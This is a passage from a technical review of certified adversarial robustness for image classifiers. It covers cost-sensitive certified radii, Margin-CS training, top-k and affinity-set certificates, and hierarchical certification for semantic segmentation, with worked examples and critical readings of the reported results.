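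It is also unclear how much of the drop in clean error comes from the cost matrix. The uniform network was trained only on worst-case bounds, while the cost-sensitive networks were also trained with the ordinary loss on unaltered images. Zhang and Evans do not report a network trained with both parts of the loss and a cost of 1 for all 90 pairs, which would isolate the effect of the matrix.

### A certified radius for each mistake

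Convex bounds become too slow for large networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore certify costly mistakes through the votes of a smoothed classifier. Let p_k be the share of noisy copies that the network labels k, y the true class and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, with 0.5 at zero, larger shares above it and smaller shares below. For a correctly classified image, the standard certified radius is

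r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(the largest p_k over all k ≠ y)].

The groupwise radius uses the largest p_k among only the classes k with a positive cost C(y, k). The pairwise radius against class j uses only p_j. All three radii are zero if the classifier misclassifies the image.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the votes on a photograph of a cat are 60 per cent "cat", 30 per cent "dog", 8 per cent "bird" and 2 per cent "truck". Only "bird" and "truck" have a cost.

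| Radius | Strongest rival considered | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | dog | 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524) | 0.19 |
| Groupwise | bird | 0.25 × (0.253 + 1.405) | 0.41 |
| Pairwise, against "truck" | truck | 0.25 × (0.253 + 2.054) | 0.58 |

The formula works because moving the image an ℓ2 distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p_y) by at most r/σ and raises the same quantity for any other class by at most r/σ. The gap of 1.658 between "cat" and "bird" therefore cannot close before a distance of 0.41. Between 0.19 and 0.41, the label can become "dog" but not "bird" or "truck".

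The ordering in the table always holds. Leaving classes out of the comparison can lower the strongest rival's share but never raise it, and a lower share gives a larger radius. The groupwise radius is therefore at least as large as the standard one, and each pairwise radius is at least as large as the groupwise one. When every wrong label has a cost, the groupwise and standard radii are equal.

Xin and colleagues compare these radii with a single ε, but one could also use the votes to check strict and loose criteria together, without a second network or retraining. The cat photograph, for example, meets requirements of 0.15 against "dog" and 0.5 against "truck".

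### From votes to a certificate

The certification algorithm of Xin and colleagues estimates the vote shares from a sample of noisy copies. It allows a failure probability of α (unrelated to the weight α above) and has five steps:

1. Classify a first batch of noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the prediction.
2. Classify a second, independent batch and count the votes for each class.
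3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the predicted class's share, at level 1 − α, and multiply its Φ⁻¹ by σ. This is the usual estimate of the standard radius.
4. Compute a second lower bound at level 1 − α/2, and an upper bound on the share of each costly class at level 1 − α/(2s), where s is the number of costly classes. Put the lower bound and the largest upper bound into the groupwise formula.
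5. Return the larger of the two radii, or abstain if neither is positive.

The usual estimate assumes that all votes not cast for the predicted class go to a single rival. With unlimited copies of the cat photograph, it would give a radius of 0.5 × 0.253 = 0.13, below the exact standard radius of 0.19. Counting each costly class separately avoids this underestimate but divides the permitted failure probability among more bounds. The usual estimate can therefore still be larger, especially when the strongest rival is a costly class. For cats and a network trained on Gaussian noise, the usual estimate was larger for 0.9 per cent of images with one costly class and 22.1 per cent with nine.

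Xin and colleagues prove that each estimate is valid with probability at least 1 − α. The algorithm returns the larger of the two, so an error in either can make the result invalid, and the same reasoning guarantees a valid result only with probability at least 1 − 1.5α. This makes little practical difference when α is small. For a pairwise radius, step 4 needs an upper bound for only one class.

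### Training for a larger radius

Votes are whole numbers and do not change smoothly with a network's parameters, so training cannot follow the gradient of the certified radius. Xin and colleagues replace each vote share with the network's average predicted probability over the noisy copies. Their method, Margin-CS, then applies this margin loss to the approximate radius v:

M(v; u) = u − v if v is between 0 and u, and 0 otherwise.

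The full loss is

the cross-entropy on noisy images + λ₁ × [the average of M(groupwise radius; γ₁) over ordinary images + λ₂ × the average, over sensitive images, of the sum over j of C(y, j) × M(pairwise radius against j; γ₂)].

An image is sensitive if its class has at least one costly mistake, and ordinary otherwise. Ordinary images have no costly classes to compare with, so their groupwise radius presumably covers every wrong label.

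The margin loss falls at a constant rate as the radius grows from 0 to u. The limit u therefore determines which images training tries to improve, not how strongly it pushes each one. A misclassified image has a negative v, so the margin loss has no effect on it until the cross-entropy loss corrects the classification. Xin and colleagues set γ₁ to 4 and γ₂ to 16, which includes more of the sensitive images.

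The weights determine how much accuracy the network loses. With λ₁ and λ₂ both at 1, overall accuracy was 69 per cent, and 22 per cent of sensitive images had a proof. With both at 6, overall accuracy was 58 per cent, and 81 per cent of sensitive images had a proof. Xin and colleagues chose 3 for both.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette

Xin and colleagues use an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 in their main experiments. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 2.3/255. They compare Margin-CS with three training methods that ignore costs. One adds Gaussian noise to the training images, SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, and MACER enlarges the standard radius directly. The reweighted versions give more weight to images of the sensitive class, here "cat".

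| Training on CIFAR-10 | Overall accuracy | Cats proved safe from every other label | Cats proved safe from "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.4% | 22.3% | 50.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 66.9% | 27.1% | 57.1% |
| MACER | 65.9% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Gaussian noise, reweighted | 64.2% | 50.6% | 72.3% |
| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 66.1% | 53.5% | 80.4% |
| Margin-CS | 67.5% | 54.8% | 92.4% |

(Margin-CS has a separate network for the last column, with an overall accuracy of 67.3 per cent.)

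When every mistake on a cat has a cost, the groupwise radius equals the standard one. The rise from 22.3 to 54.8 per cent therefore comes almost entirely from training. Reweighting SmoothAdv achieves all but 1.3 points of that rise, and the remainder could be chance. No result has error bars, and an appendix table gives 58.3 per cent instead of 54.8 for what appear to be the same Margin-CS settings.

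Margin-CS has a clearer advantage when the only mistake with a cost is labelling a cat as a dog, at 92.4 per cent compared with 80.4 per cent for reweighting. Reweighting multiplies the loss of the whole image, so it treats all mistakes on cats alike, while Margin-CS can concentrate on one wrong label.

The reweighting effect is surprisingly large, given that Xin and colleagues report that a weight of only 1.1 worked best in nearly all cases. Their formula may explain this, because it averages the loss separately over sensitive and ordinary images. If the code does the same, the cat images together count slightly more than the other nine classes combined.

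The robust-cost figures are harder to interpret. When only one mistake carries a cost, the robust cost should be that cost times the share of images without a proof. For "cat" labelled "dog", that share is 49.6 per cent after Gaussian training and 19.6 per cent after reweighted SmoothAdv, but the reported robust costs are 0.18 and 0.31 respectively. No single cost for the mistake would give both figures, so the shares of images with a proof are safer to compare.

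Imagenette contains photographs from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, and the sensitive class here is "gas pump". SmoothMix, another baseline, trains on mixtures of images and adversarial examples.

| Training on Imagenette | Overall accuracy | Gas pumps proved safe from every other label |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80.3% | 64.6% |
| SmoothMix | 80.2% | 64.3% |
| SmoothAdv | 80.6% | 59.5% |
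| Gaussian noise, reweighted | 74.6% | 73.3% |
| SmoothMix, reweighted | 77.6% | 66.6% |
| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 76.1% | 68.9% |
| Margin-CS | 79.6% | 81.1% |

Reweighting lowers overall accuracy by 2.6 to 5.7 points here, while Margin-CS stays within about a point of the networks trained without costs. On the full ImageNet, however, with "street sign" as the sensitive class, Margin-CS lowers overall accuracy from 58.4 to 53.4 per cent compared with Gaussian training, while raising the share with a proof from 58 to 84 per cent.

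Xin and colleagues also tested Zhang and Evans's method on the mistake of labelling a cat as a dog, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. It proved 92.4 per cent of cats safe from this mistake, nearly as many as Margin-CS, which reached 93.5 per cent. Its overall accuracy was only 61.2 per cent, compared with 80.9 per cent for Margin-CS, but its proofs hold with certainty rather than with high probability, as those of Margin-CS do.

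### Mistakes without a cost

A cost-sensitive network could protect well against the costly mistakes by giving up protection against the others. Overall accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal this, because it averages over all classes and does not measure robustness.

Zhang and Evans show heat maps of the robust error for every pair of classes in the tasks where costs vary in size. For the animal-to-vehicle network, however, they report neither the overall robust error nor the robust error on mistakes without a cost, so a reader cannot tell how easily that network confuses a cat with a dog at 2/255.

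In an appendix, Xin and colleagues compare MACER with the Margin-CS network whose sensitive class is "cat". The error on unaltered cats falls from 40.1 per cent with MACER to 11.1 per cent with Margin-CS, but the share of dogs labelled "cat" rises from 13.6 to 44.3 per cent, almost equal to the share labelled "dog". The total error on dogs rises from 31.0 to 53.5 per cent, even though the share given other wrong labels falls from 17.4 to 9.2 per cent.

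These changes nearly cancel out in overall accuracy. With ten equally common classes, the improvement on cats adds 2.9 points and the decline on dogs removes about 2.3. The network has moved the boundary between the two classes towards the dogs, which protects cats but makes dogs easier to misclassify.

The error under attack also rises for dogs, although Xin and colleagues show this only in a heat map. They describe the change as acceptable for their cost matrix, provided overall error stays under control, and suggest more balanced training as future work. They say certified radii improve less for images outside the sensitive class. The appendix does not make a similar comparison for the network in which only "dog" has a cost, so its robustness against misclassifying a cat as a frog is unknown.

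### Benign and malignant lesions

HAM10k is a collection of 10,015 photographs of pigmented skin lesions. Xin and colleagues divide the lesions into benign and malignant. By their count, 1,627, or about 16 per cent, are malignant. They penalise labelling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse.

With only two classes, each lesion has one possible wrong label, so the three certified radii are identical and any gain must come from training. Margin-CS reaches 83.2 per cent accuracy, the highest of the eight methods, but a program that always answered "benign" would be right about 84 per cent of the time. Recall (the share of malignant lesions that the classifier finds) and precision (the share of its malignant labels that are right) are more informative. The table converts both into numbers per 1,000 lesions, assuming that about 162 of the 1,000 test lesions are malignant,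 the same proportion as in the whole collection.

| Training on HAM10k | Malignant lesions found | Malignant lesions proved safe at 0.5 | Benign lesions labelled malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 24 | 19 | 23 |
| MACER | 41 | 34 | 41 |
| Gaussian noise, reweighted | 32 | 32 | 53 |
| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 38 | 35 | 58 |
| Margin-CS | 67 | 56 | 62 |

Margin-CS finds nearly three times as many malignant lesions as Gaussian training, with a similar increase in false alarms. It also finds far more than the reweighted networks, with nearly the same number of false alarms. But it misses 95 of the 162 malignant lesions even without an attack, so nobody could use it for diagnosis.

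The classifier does poorly even by the cost matrix. Missing 95 malignant lesions at a cost of 10 each and raising 62 false alarms at 1 each gives a total cost of 1,012. A program that labelled every lesion malignant would have a total cost of only 838, and no attacker could change its answer. A cost matrix alone can therefore favour a useless classifier, so an engineer also needs a minimum for ordinary performance in each class.

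Xin and colleagues also say that a standard classifier has 3.4 per cent precision and 39.3 per cent recall on HAM10k. They have probably switched the two figures, because with HAM10k's share of malignant lesions, such a classifier would have to flag more images than the collection contains.

### When similar classes are costly to confuse

Setting radii by similarity would probably give benign and malignant lesions a loose criterion, although a doctor would want a strict one against missing a malignant lesion. Similarity can also be a poor guide to harm for road signs. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tests three dangerous confusions: speed-limit signs read as the lowest limit, speed-limit signs read as the highest, and stop signs read as speed-limit signs. In its results, the stop sign seems the hardest to attack, probably because it looks different from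 the others. A loose criterion among speed limits would therefore reduce protection where attacks are easier and could still make a car drive at the highest limit.

To choose a radius, an engineer needs to know how similar two classes are, which indicates how much accuracy a guarantee is likely to sacrifice, and how harmful it is to confuse them, which indicates how valuable the guarantee is. For cats and dogs in a photo album, a strict criterion sacrifices a lot of accuracy for little benefit. For lesions, it may be worth the extra false alarms. Because missing a malignant lesion does more harm than flagging a benign one, the engineer can make the criterion strict for malignant lesions and loose for benign ones.

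### Costs in malware detection, medicine and driving

Malware detection has the clearest case for unequal costs, because attackers only try to make malware look clean. AIhub's *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (2023) makes the same point about spammers, who want a filter to pass their messages, never to block legitimate ones. The underlying paper, *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023), applies this to 24 classes of malware. One classifier separates clean files from malware, with certificates only for malware, and a second then identifies the class of malware. In a cost matrix, malware labelled "clean" would have a positive cost and every other mistake a cost of zero.

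Work from 2026 mostly builds this asymmetry into the training data or the evaluation instead of a matrix. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe each program by 2,381 features, divided into groups of about 50. For every training file that a first classifier labels malicious, they create 15 variants by deleting a fifth of the groups and adding noise to some of the remaining features. They leave benign files unchanged. The final classifier takes a majority vote over 50 such variants of a new file, and the votes determine a certified radius.

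*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it makes previously detected malware escape detection. The detection threshold is usually chosen to produce a fixed rate of false alarms on benign files. Fixing this rate can be easier than setting a cost ratio, and it rules out a detector that flags everything.

Some recent medical studies still give errors in both directions the same weight. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measures attack success as the percentage of images that a model misclassifies after the attack, regardless of the wrong diagnosis. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* tests classifiers on 569 breast cases, 212 of them malignant, and averages the test error over 17 attack radii, so a missed cancer counts as much as a false alarm.

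*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) weights each training example by 1 + λc, where c is the cost of the failure it records. This method resembles the ordinary cost-sensitive training that produced no proofs in Zhang and Evans's MNIST test. No work from 2026 appears to train a certifiably robust classifier on an explicit cost matrix in medicine, malware detection or driving.

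Costs may also need to vary within a class, since some malignant lesions are more urgent than others. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) assigns each example a cost and multiplies its training loss by that cost. The margin loss of Xin and colleagues could include such costs with little change, because it already computes a radius for every image.

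## Certifying a set of similar classes instead of one label

Pairwise radii and cost matrices depend on an image's true class, which nobody knows once a classifier is in use. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) bases its guarantees on the classifier's output instead. The classifier may return a small set of labels, such as "leopard or jaguar", guaranteeing that no change within the radius alters the set. An attacker can still influence which label in the set scores highest, but that may not matter for a satellite picture of a road through a field, where "highway" and "annual crop" are both reasonable labels.

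### Three definitions

Let F^k(x) be the set of the k classes with the highest scores on image x. The ordinary guarantee requires the highest-scoring class to stay the same throughout the radius ε. Leino and Fredrikson define three alternatives:

- Top-k robustness: F^k(x′) = F^k(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, for a k fixed in advance. The order within the set can change.
- Relaxed top-K robustness: top-k robustness holds for at least one k from 1 to K.
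- Affinity robustness: top-k robustness holds for at least one k whose set F^k(x) fits inside an affinity set, a set of classes that the engineer allows the classifier to confuse.

(The formula they print for the relaxed version would let k differ from one altered image to the next, but their explanation and proof use one k for the whole region.)

Top-k robustness sounds looser than the ordinary guarantee, but it is not. Suppose that no change within the radius can shift the difference between two scores by more than 1:

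| Scores for cat, dog, truck | Is {cat} provably stable? | Is {cat, dog} provably stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 2.0, 1.5 | yes | no |
| 3.0, 2.8, 0.5 | no | yes |
| 5.0, 3.0, 1.0 | yes | yes |
| 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 | no | no |

With the first set of scores, "dog" and "truck" may swap ranks, which would change the top two from {cat, dog} to {cat, truck}. The classifier is then top-1 robust but not top-2 robust. For accuracy, top-1 implies top-2, because a correct label ranked first is also among the top two. Relaxed top-K robustness restores this implication by letting k vary between images. With K = 2, the first image passes because {cat} is stable, and the second passes because {cat, dog} is stable.

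If {cat, dog} is an affinity set, the first three images also meet the affinity guarantee. An image whose top two classes were {cat, truck} could pass the relaxed top-2 test but would fail the affinity test unless {cat} alone were stable. Affinity robustness thus applies one radius to confusions that leave the affinity set and no criterion to confusions inside it. This is much like the single network of Wang and colleagues when robustness is required only between groups.

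Affinity sets can overlap, whereas clustering puts each class in exactly one group. Leino and Fredrikson use overlapping sets for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft with five possible instructions, from "hard left" through "clear of conflict" to "hard right". Each pair of neighbouring instructions is an affinity set, so "left" can share a set with "hard left" or "clear of conflict", but never with "right". On synthetic data at a radius of 0.01, their network gave a correct and certified answer for 74.9 per cent of inputs, each in a single pass. DeepSafe, a 2018 method by Gopinath and colleagues that uses a formal solver to search for regions it can certify, took 7.6 hours on average for each input it certified and timed out after 12 hours on 16 per cent of inputs.

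### From score limits to a certificate

To prove that a set is stable, one needs a limit on how fast the scores can change. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit, because it bounds the change in a function's output per unit of distance that its input moves. If K_ji is a Lipschitz constant for the difference f_j − f_i, moving the image by ε changes this difference by at most εK_ji. For each k, Leino and Fredrikson compute the smallest margin that remains after the worst such change:

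m_k(x) = the minimum of f_j(x) − f_i(x) − εK_ji over all classes j in F^k(x) and all classes i outside it.

If m_k(x) is positive, no class outside the set F^k(x) can overtake any class in it, so the set is stable. The final value m(x) is the largest m_k(x) among the permitted values of k. For relaxed top-K robustness, the permitted values are 1 to K. For affinity robustness, they are the values for which F^k(x) is contained in an affinity set.

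The network abstains when m(x) is negative. It does this through an extra output, whose score is the highest ordinary score minus m(x). In the third row of the table, both margins are 1.0, so the extra output scores 4.0 and the network returns "cat", which scores 5.0. In the last row, both margins are −0.4, so the extra output scores 3.4. This is higher than the 3.0 for "cat", so the network abstains.

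That abstention may be more cautious than an engineer needs. "Cat" leads "truck" by 1.2, and that lead can shrink by at most 1, so "truck" cannot come first and the top label must be "cat" or "dog". The certificate fails because it must hold for the whole set, and "dog" might fall below "truck". An engineer who only wants the final label to stay among the animals could check only the top class's lead over each vehicle.

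*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced the extra output for single labels. The output also simplifies training. Abstaining is never the right answer for a training image, so an ordinary classification loss penalises the network both for wrong labels and for correct labels it cannot certify. To lower the loss, the network has to widen its margins or make its scores change more slowly as the input changes.

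They calculate the Lipschitz constants by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. If three layers stretch a change by at most 2, 3 and 0.5, the whole network stretches it by at most 3. This limit holds for every image, so a program can compute it once in advance, and certifying a new image then takes hardly longer than classifying it. The limit is often too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. This makes the network abstain more often than necessary. Leino and colleagues prove that this weakness is avoidable in principle, because whenever limits calculated separately around each point can certify a finite set of points, some other network can certify the same points with a single global limit. They add that training may not find that network.

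### Where certified sets can meet

Leino and colleagues also prove that two images with different certified labels must be more than 2ε apart, because both are certified at the same radius ε. An ordinary certified network therefore has to abstain on images in a band between "cat" and "dog".

The definitions imply a weaker condition for certified sets: if two images are at most 2ε apart, one image's set must contain the other's. This is because both sets must consist of top-scoring classes at the point halfway between the images, and the top one, top two and top three classes at any point are nested. A region certified as {cat} can therefore border a region certified as {cat, dog}, which can border a region certified as {dog}. The network can output "cat or dog" where it would otherwise have abstained.

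By the same argument, an attacker who alters an image certified as {cat, dog} may change the output to {cat}, a larger set that includes both animals, or no answer. The attacker cannot change it to the certified set {truck} or {cat, truck}.

### Results on satellite pictures and photographs

Leino and Fredrikson tested the guarantees on three image datasets at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, or 36/255. A change of this size, spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image, moves each colour value by less than 1/255 of its range. The datasets were EuroSAT, which has satellite images in ten land-use classes; CIFAR-100, which has 20 superclasses of five classes each; and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

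In the table, an image counts as a success if the network certifies a set that contains the true label. Under the ordinary guarantee, the set has one member, so the success rate is 100 per cent minus the verified error. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Collection and guarantee | Certified set contains the true label | Network abstains | Certified set lacks the true label |
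|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, one label | 74.9% | 20.4% | 4.7% |
| EuroSAT, highway and river sets | 79.8% | 17.0% | 3.2% |
| EuroSAT, highway, river and agriculture sets | 81.9% | 15.1% | 3.0% |
| EuroSAT, any set of up to three | 90.8% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, one label | 28.1% | 64.0% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100, sets within a superclass | 32.3% | 59.9% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100, any set of up to five | 36.0% | 56.2% | 7.8% |
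| Tiny-ImageNet, one label | 22.4% | 63.9% | 13.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, any set of up to five | 27.7% | 44.7% | 27.6% |

The highway and river sets allow any EuroSAT class to share a set with "highway" and "river", because roads and rivers run through all kinds of land and can look alike in a small picture. The agriculture version also lets "annual crop" share a set with "permanent crop". With only these groupings allowed, the network gains 7 of the 16 percentage points that it gains when it may group any three classes.

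The network with the ordinary guarantee abstained on 39 per cent of highway pictures. The network that could return up to three labels certified 72 per cent of those, often with a plausible set such as "highway" and "residential buildings" for a road near a neighbourhood.

On CIFAR-100, 78 per cent of the sets certified by the any-five network fit inside one superclass, although the network was trained without superclass information. This figure presumably includes single-label sets, which always fit, so it is a poor measure of how well the network groups classes without that information.

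The Tiny-ImageNet results show the risk of judging these methods by how rarely they abstain. Allowing up to five labels lowers the abstention rate by 19 points but raises the success rate by only 5. The other 14 points come from images whose certified set lacks the true label. A certificate proves only that an answer is stable, and half of this network's certified answers are wrong.

### How much of the gain comes from the definition

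Each row of the table defines success differently. A network that picked three of EuroSAT's ten classes at random would include the true label 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if it picked one. When an image has several stable sets, Leino and Fredrikson count the largest, which is the most likely to contain the true label. A rise from 74.9 to 90.8 per cent therefore does not mean that the network got better at recognising land use.

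Leino and Fredrikson score each network only by the guarantee it was trained for, which doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the relaxed definition. The simplest way to separate them would be to apply the relaxed definition to the network trained for single labels. If that network already certified the right set of up to three classes for, say, 88 per cent of pictures, training would account for less than 3 points of the gain.

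They offer two pieces of evidence that training helped too. On CIFAR-100, the any-five network certified a single label for 5 per cent of the images on which the ordinary network abstained, or about 3 per cent of all test images. But two networks trained separately will always disagree on some images, and the paper does not report how many images only the ordinary network certified with a single label. Without that number, we can't tell whether the 5 per cent is a net improvement or is offset by losses on other images.

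The second piece of evidence is more convincing. For 22 per cent of the images that the any-five network certified, the certified set crossed superclass boundaries. Rejecting those images would raise the network's abstention rate from 56.2 to about 66 per cent, or somewhat less if some of them have a smaller stable set within a superclass. A network trained with the superclasses as affinity sets abstains on only 59.9 per cent of images. Training on the intended sets therefore seems to work better than filtering the output of a looser network. By this estimate, the filtered network would abstain about as often as the ordinary one.

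The CIFAR-100 comparison also isolates the effect of affinity sets better than the EuroSAT comparison, because all three of its networks used the same loss. On EuroSAT, the ordinary network used a version of TRADES and the affinity networks used plain cross-entropy, so part of the difference could come from the loss.

### Keeping one label in the list

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, had already certified lists of labels, but with a different promise. Their guarantee keeps one chosen label among the k labels with the most votes from noisy copies, while the rest of the list can change. The certified radius R of the chosen label solves

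Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = the minimum over t from 1 to k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_t) + R/σ) / t,

where p is the label's share of the vote and s_t is the combined share of the t weakest among its k strongest rivals. The left side is the lowest share to which an attacker can push the label. The right side is the smallest of the highest average shares that these groups of rivals can reach. The label leaves the list only if all k rivals overtake it, so it is safe as long as one of those averages stays below its own share.

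In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, "cat" had 60 per cent of the votes, "dog" 30 and "bird" 8. To push "cat" out of the top two, an attacker must get both "dog" and "bird" above it, so its top-two radius is the radius against "bird", 0.41.

Combining rivals helps when they are equally strong. If "cat" has 40 per cent of the votes and two rivals have 30 per cent each, comparing "cat" with one rival gives a top-two radius of 0.07. But the three shares cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so both rivals can overtake "cat" only if its share falls below a third, which requires a change of 0.09 to the input. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified without further assumptions about the underlying network.

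At a radius of 0.5, they certified that the true label stayed in first place for 45.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, in the top two for 58.8 per cent and in the top three for 67.2 per cent. On ImageNet, the figures were 46.6 per cent for first place, 57.8 per cent for the top three and 62.8 per cent for the top five. Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the image and holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, whereas the Lipschitz certificate needs one pass through the network and holds with certainty.

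Leino and Fredrikson object that this test needs the true label. A developer can calculate whether "cat" stays in the top three for a labelled photograph of a cat, but a deployed classifier has no true label to identify which member of its list to protect. It could protect all of them by using the smallest of their radii. That would guarantee that the whole list stays the same, which is top-k robustness, but an image with a secure first label could then fail because of an insecure third one.

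The objection applies more to how Jia and colleagues measure accuracy than to their theorem, which holds for any label. A deployed system could report a separate radius for each label on its list, such as 0.4 for "cat" staying in the top three and 0.2 for "dog". But it could not report that the list excludes dissimilar classes, because an attacker can move "truck" into first place on a photograph of a cat while "cat" stays in the top three.

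The defence in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still protects the true label, but against a different attack, in which the attacker can repaint one region of the image (the patch) however they like. The defence classifies many copies of the image, each with a different part hidden, and counts the labels as votes. The patch can influence only the copies in which it is at least partly visible.

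In an example from Zhou and colleagues, 9 copies vote for "panda", 4 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", and a patch controls three of the panda votes. "Panda" keeps 6 votes. Either of the other classes could reach 7, so older methods assume that both could overtake "panda" and certify only that it stays in the top three. But for both to draw level with "panda" would take four votes, two for each, and the patch controls only three. Their method, CostCert, adds up the votes needed and certifies that "panda" stays in the top two for this position of the patch. They report that with patches 96 pixels wide on ImageNet, CostCert kept a certified accuracy of up to 57.3 per cent, while that of the older PatchGuard had fallen to zero.

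### Coarser labels for uncertain pixels

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, so a certificate has to cover millions of decisions at once. SegCertify (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) uses randomized smoothing and abstains on individual pixels. It certifies a pixel if one class would get more than a fraction τ of the votes over noisy copies of the image. The certified ℓ2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), or 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

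Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, found that the votes on abstained pixels often split between related classes. Their method, AdaptiveCertify, moves such a pixel up a class hierarchy until a certificate becomes more likely:

1. Classify ten noisy copies of the image and average the class probabilities for each pixel.
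2. Choose a level of the hierarchy for each pixel. The closer the two highest probabilities are, the coarser the level.
3. Classify a fresh batch of noisy copies and replace each pixel's label with the class above it at the chosen level.
4. Certify the pixel if a statistical test shows that the coarse class has a share above τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The fresh batch matters because choosing the level and testing it on the same votes would make the test too easy to pass.

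Suppose 100 copies give a pixel 55 votes for "car", 44 for "truck" and 1 for "road". No single class comes close to 75 per cent, but "car" and "truck" together give "vehicle" 99 votes. In a Cityscapes street scene, a pixel needs at least 98 votes out of 100 to pass, because the method divides its permitted error probability of 0.001 equally among about 2.1 million pixels.

The Lipschitz certificate abstained on scores of 3.0, 2.4 and 1.8 because its proof needed a clear gap below some class in the ranking. Adding the votes within "vehicle" avoids this problem, because their split among the classes does not matter as long as few votes go elsewhere.

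The table gives the results for 200 images from each collection at a radius of 0.17. ACDC shows street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and the other two collections contain everyday scenes.

| Collection | Fine classes | Abstained pixels, SegCertify | Abstained pixels, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
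| ACDC | 19 | 21% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| PASCAL-Context | 59 | 20% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 171 | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

AdaptiveCertify thus recovers between 2 and 7 per cent of all pixels, or between a fifth and a third of those on which SegCertify abstained. More noise makes the difference larger. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.34, abstentions on Cityscapes fall from 26 per cent with SegCertify to 15 per cent with AdaptiveCertify. Pixels near the edges of objects are hardest for both methods. In a test on 100 Cityscapes images, SegCertify abstained on 19.3 per cent of edge pixels and AdaptiveCertify on 13.7 per cent.

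These radii are small for such large images. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an attacker who spreads a change of 0.17 evenly over a Cityscapes image moves each value by less than a fiftieth of a step. The attacker could instead change a single value by 43 steps.

### Scoring the loss of detail

A method could certify every pixel by labelling it "everything". To discourage this, Anani and colleagues score each correctly certified pixel by

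1 − log G / log N,

where N is the number of fine classes and G is the number of fine classes that the certified label covers. Abstained and wrongly labelled pixels score zero, and the average over all pixels is the certified information gain. With 19 classes, a fine label such as "car" scores 1, a coarse label that covers four classes scores 0.53 and one that covers all 19 scores 0. If a method uses only fine labels, the score equals its certified accuracy.

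By this measure, the improvements are modest. On COCO-Stuff-10K, cutting abstentions by 7 percentage points raises the score by only 0.02. Anani and colleagues chose the thresholds for moving up the hierarchy by maximising this score on the first 100 test images of each collection, which are among the 200 in the results. A gain of 0.01 could partly reflect this choice.

The score depends on how many classes a label covers, not on how harmful it would be to confuse them. In Cityscapes, some uncertain pixels alternate between "building" and "person", which the hierarchy groups under "obstacle". That label is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not for one that has to predict whether the obstacle will step into the road. A label covering four kinds of vegetation would score the same as one covering four classes with very different consequences. To account for harm, an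 engineer could replace the logarithms in the score with entries from a cost matrix.

The proof also assumes that each pixel's level is fixed, but the program chooses it from noisy copies of the image it receives, so an altered image may lead to a different level. This resembles the flaw that Mangal and colleagues found in cascades, where the certificate did not account for the switch between networks. The consequences are mild here. If "vehicle" has a share above τ on the original image, it keeps more than half of the votes everywhere within the radius, so no class outside "vehicle" can reach τ, which is at least 0.5. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, the program can return "car", "vehicle" or a broader class that includes vehicles, or it can abstain, but it cannot return "road".

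### Faster certificates for segmentation

Work from 2025 has improved the underlying certificates more than the class hierarchy. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* builds on SegCertify's rule of certifying stable pixels and abstaining on the rest. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* compares AdaptiveCertify with another method for verifying segmentation networks on Cityscapes.

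*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's Lipschitz constant instead of noisy copies. Each pixel's certified ℓ2 radius is the lead of its top class over the runner-up, divided by √2 times that constant. Since an attacker has one budget, ε, for the whole image, the method also limits how many pixels can change together. It adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, until the total exceeds ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.05 and the budget were 0.1, every pixel would count as vulnerable on its own, but an attacker could change at most four together, because 4 × 0.05² = 0.1².

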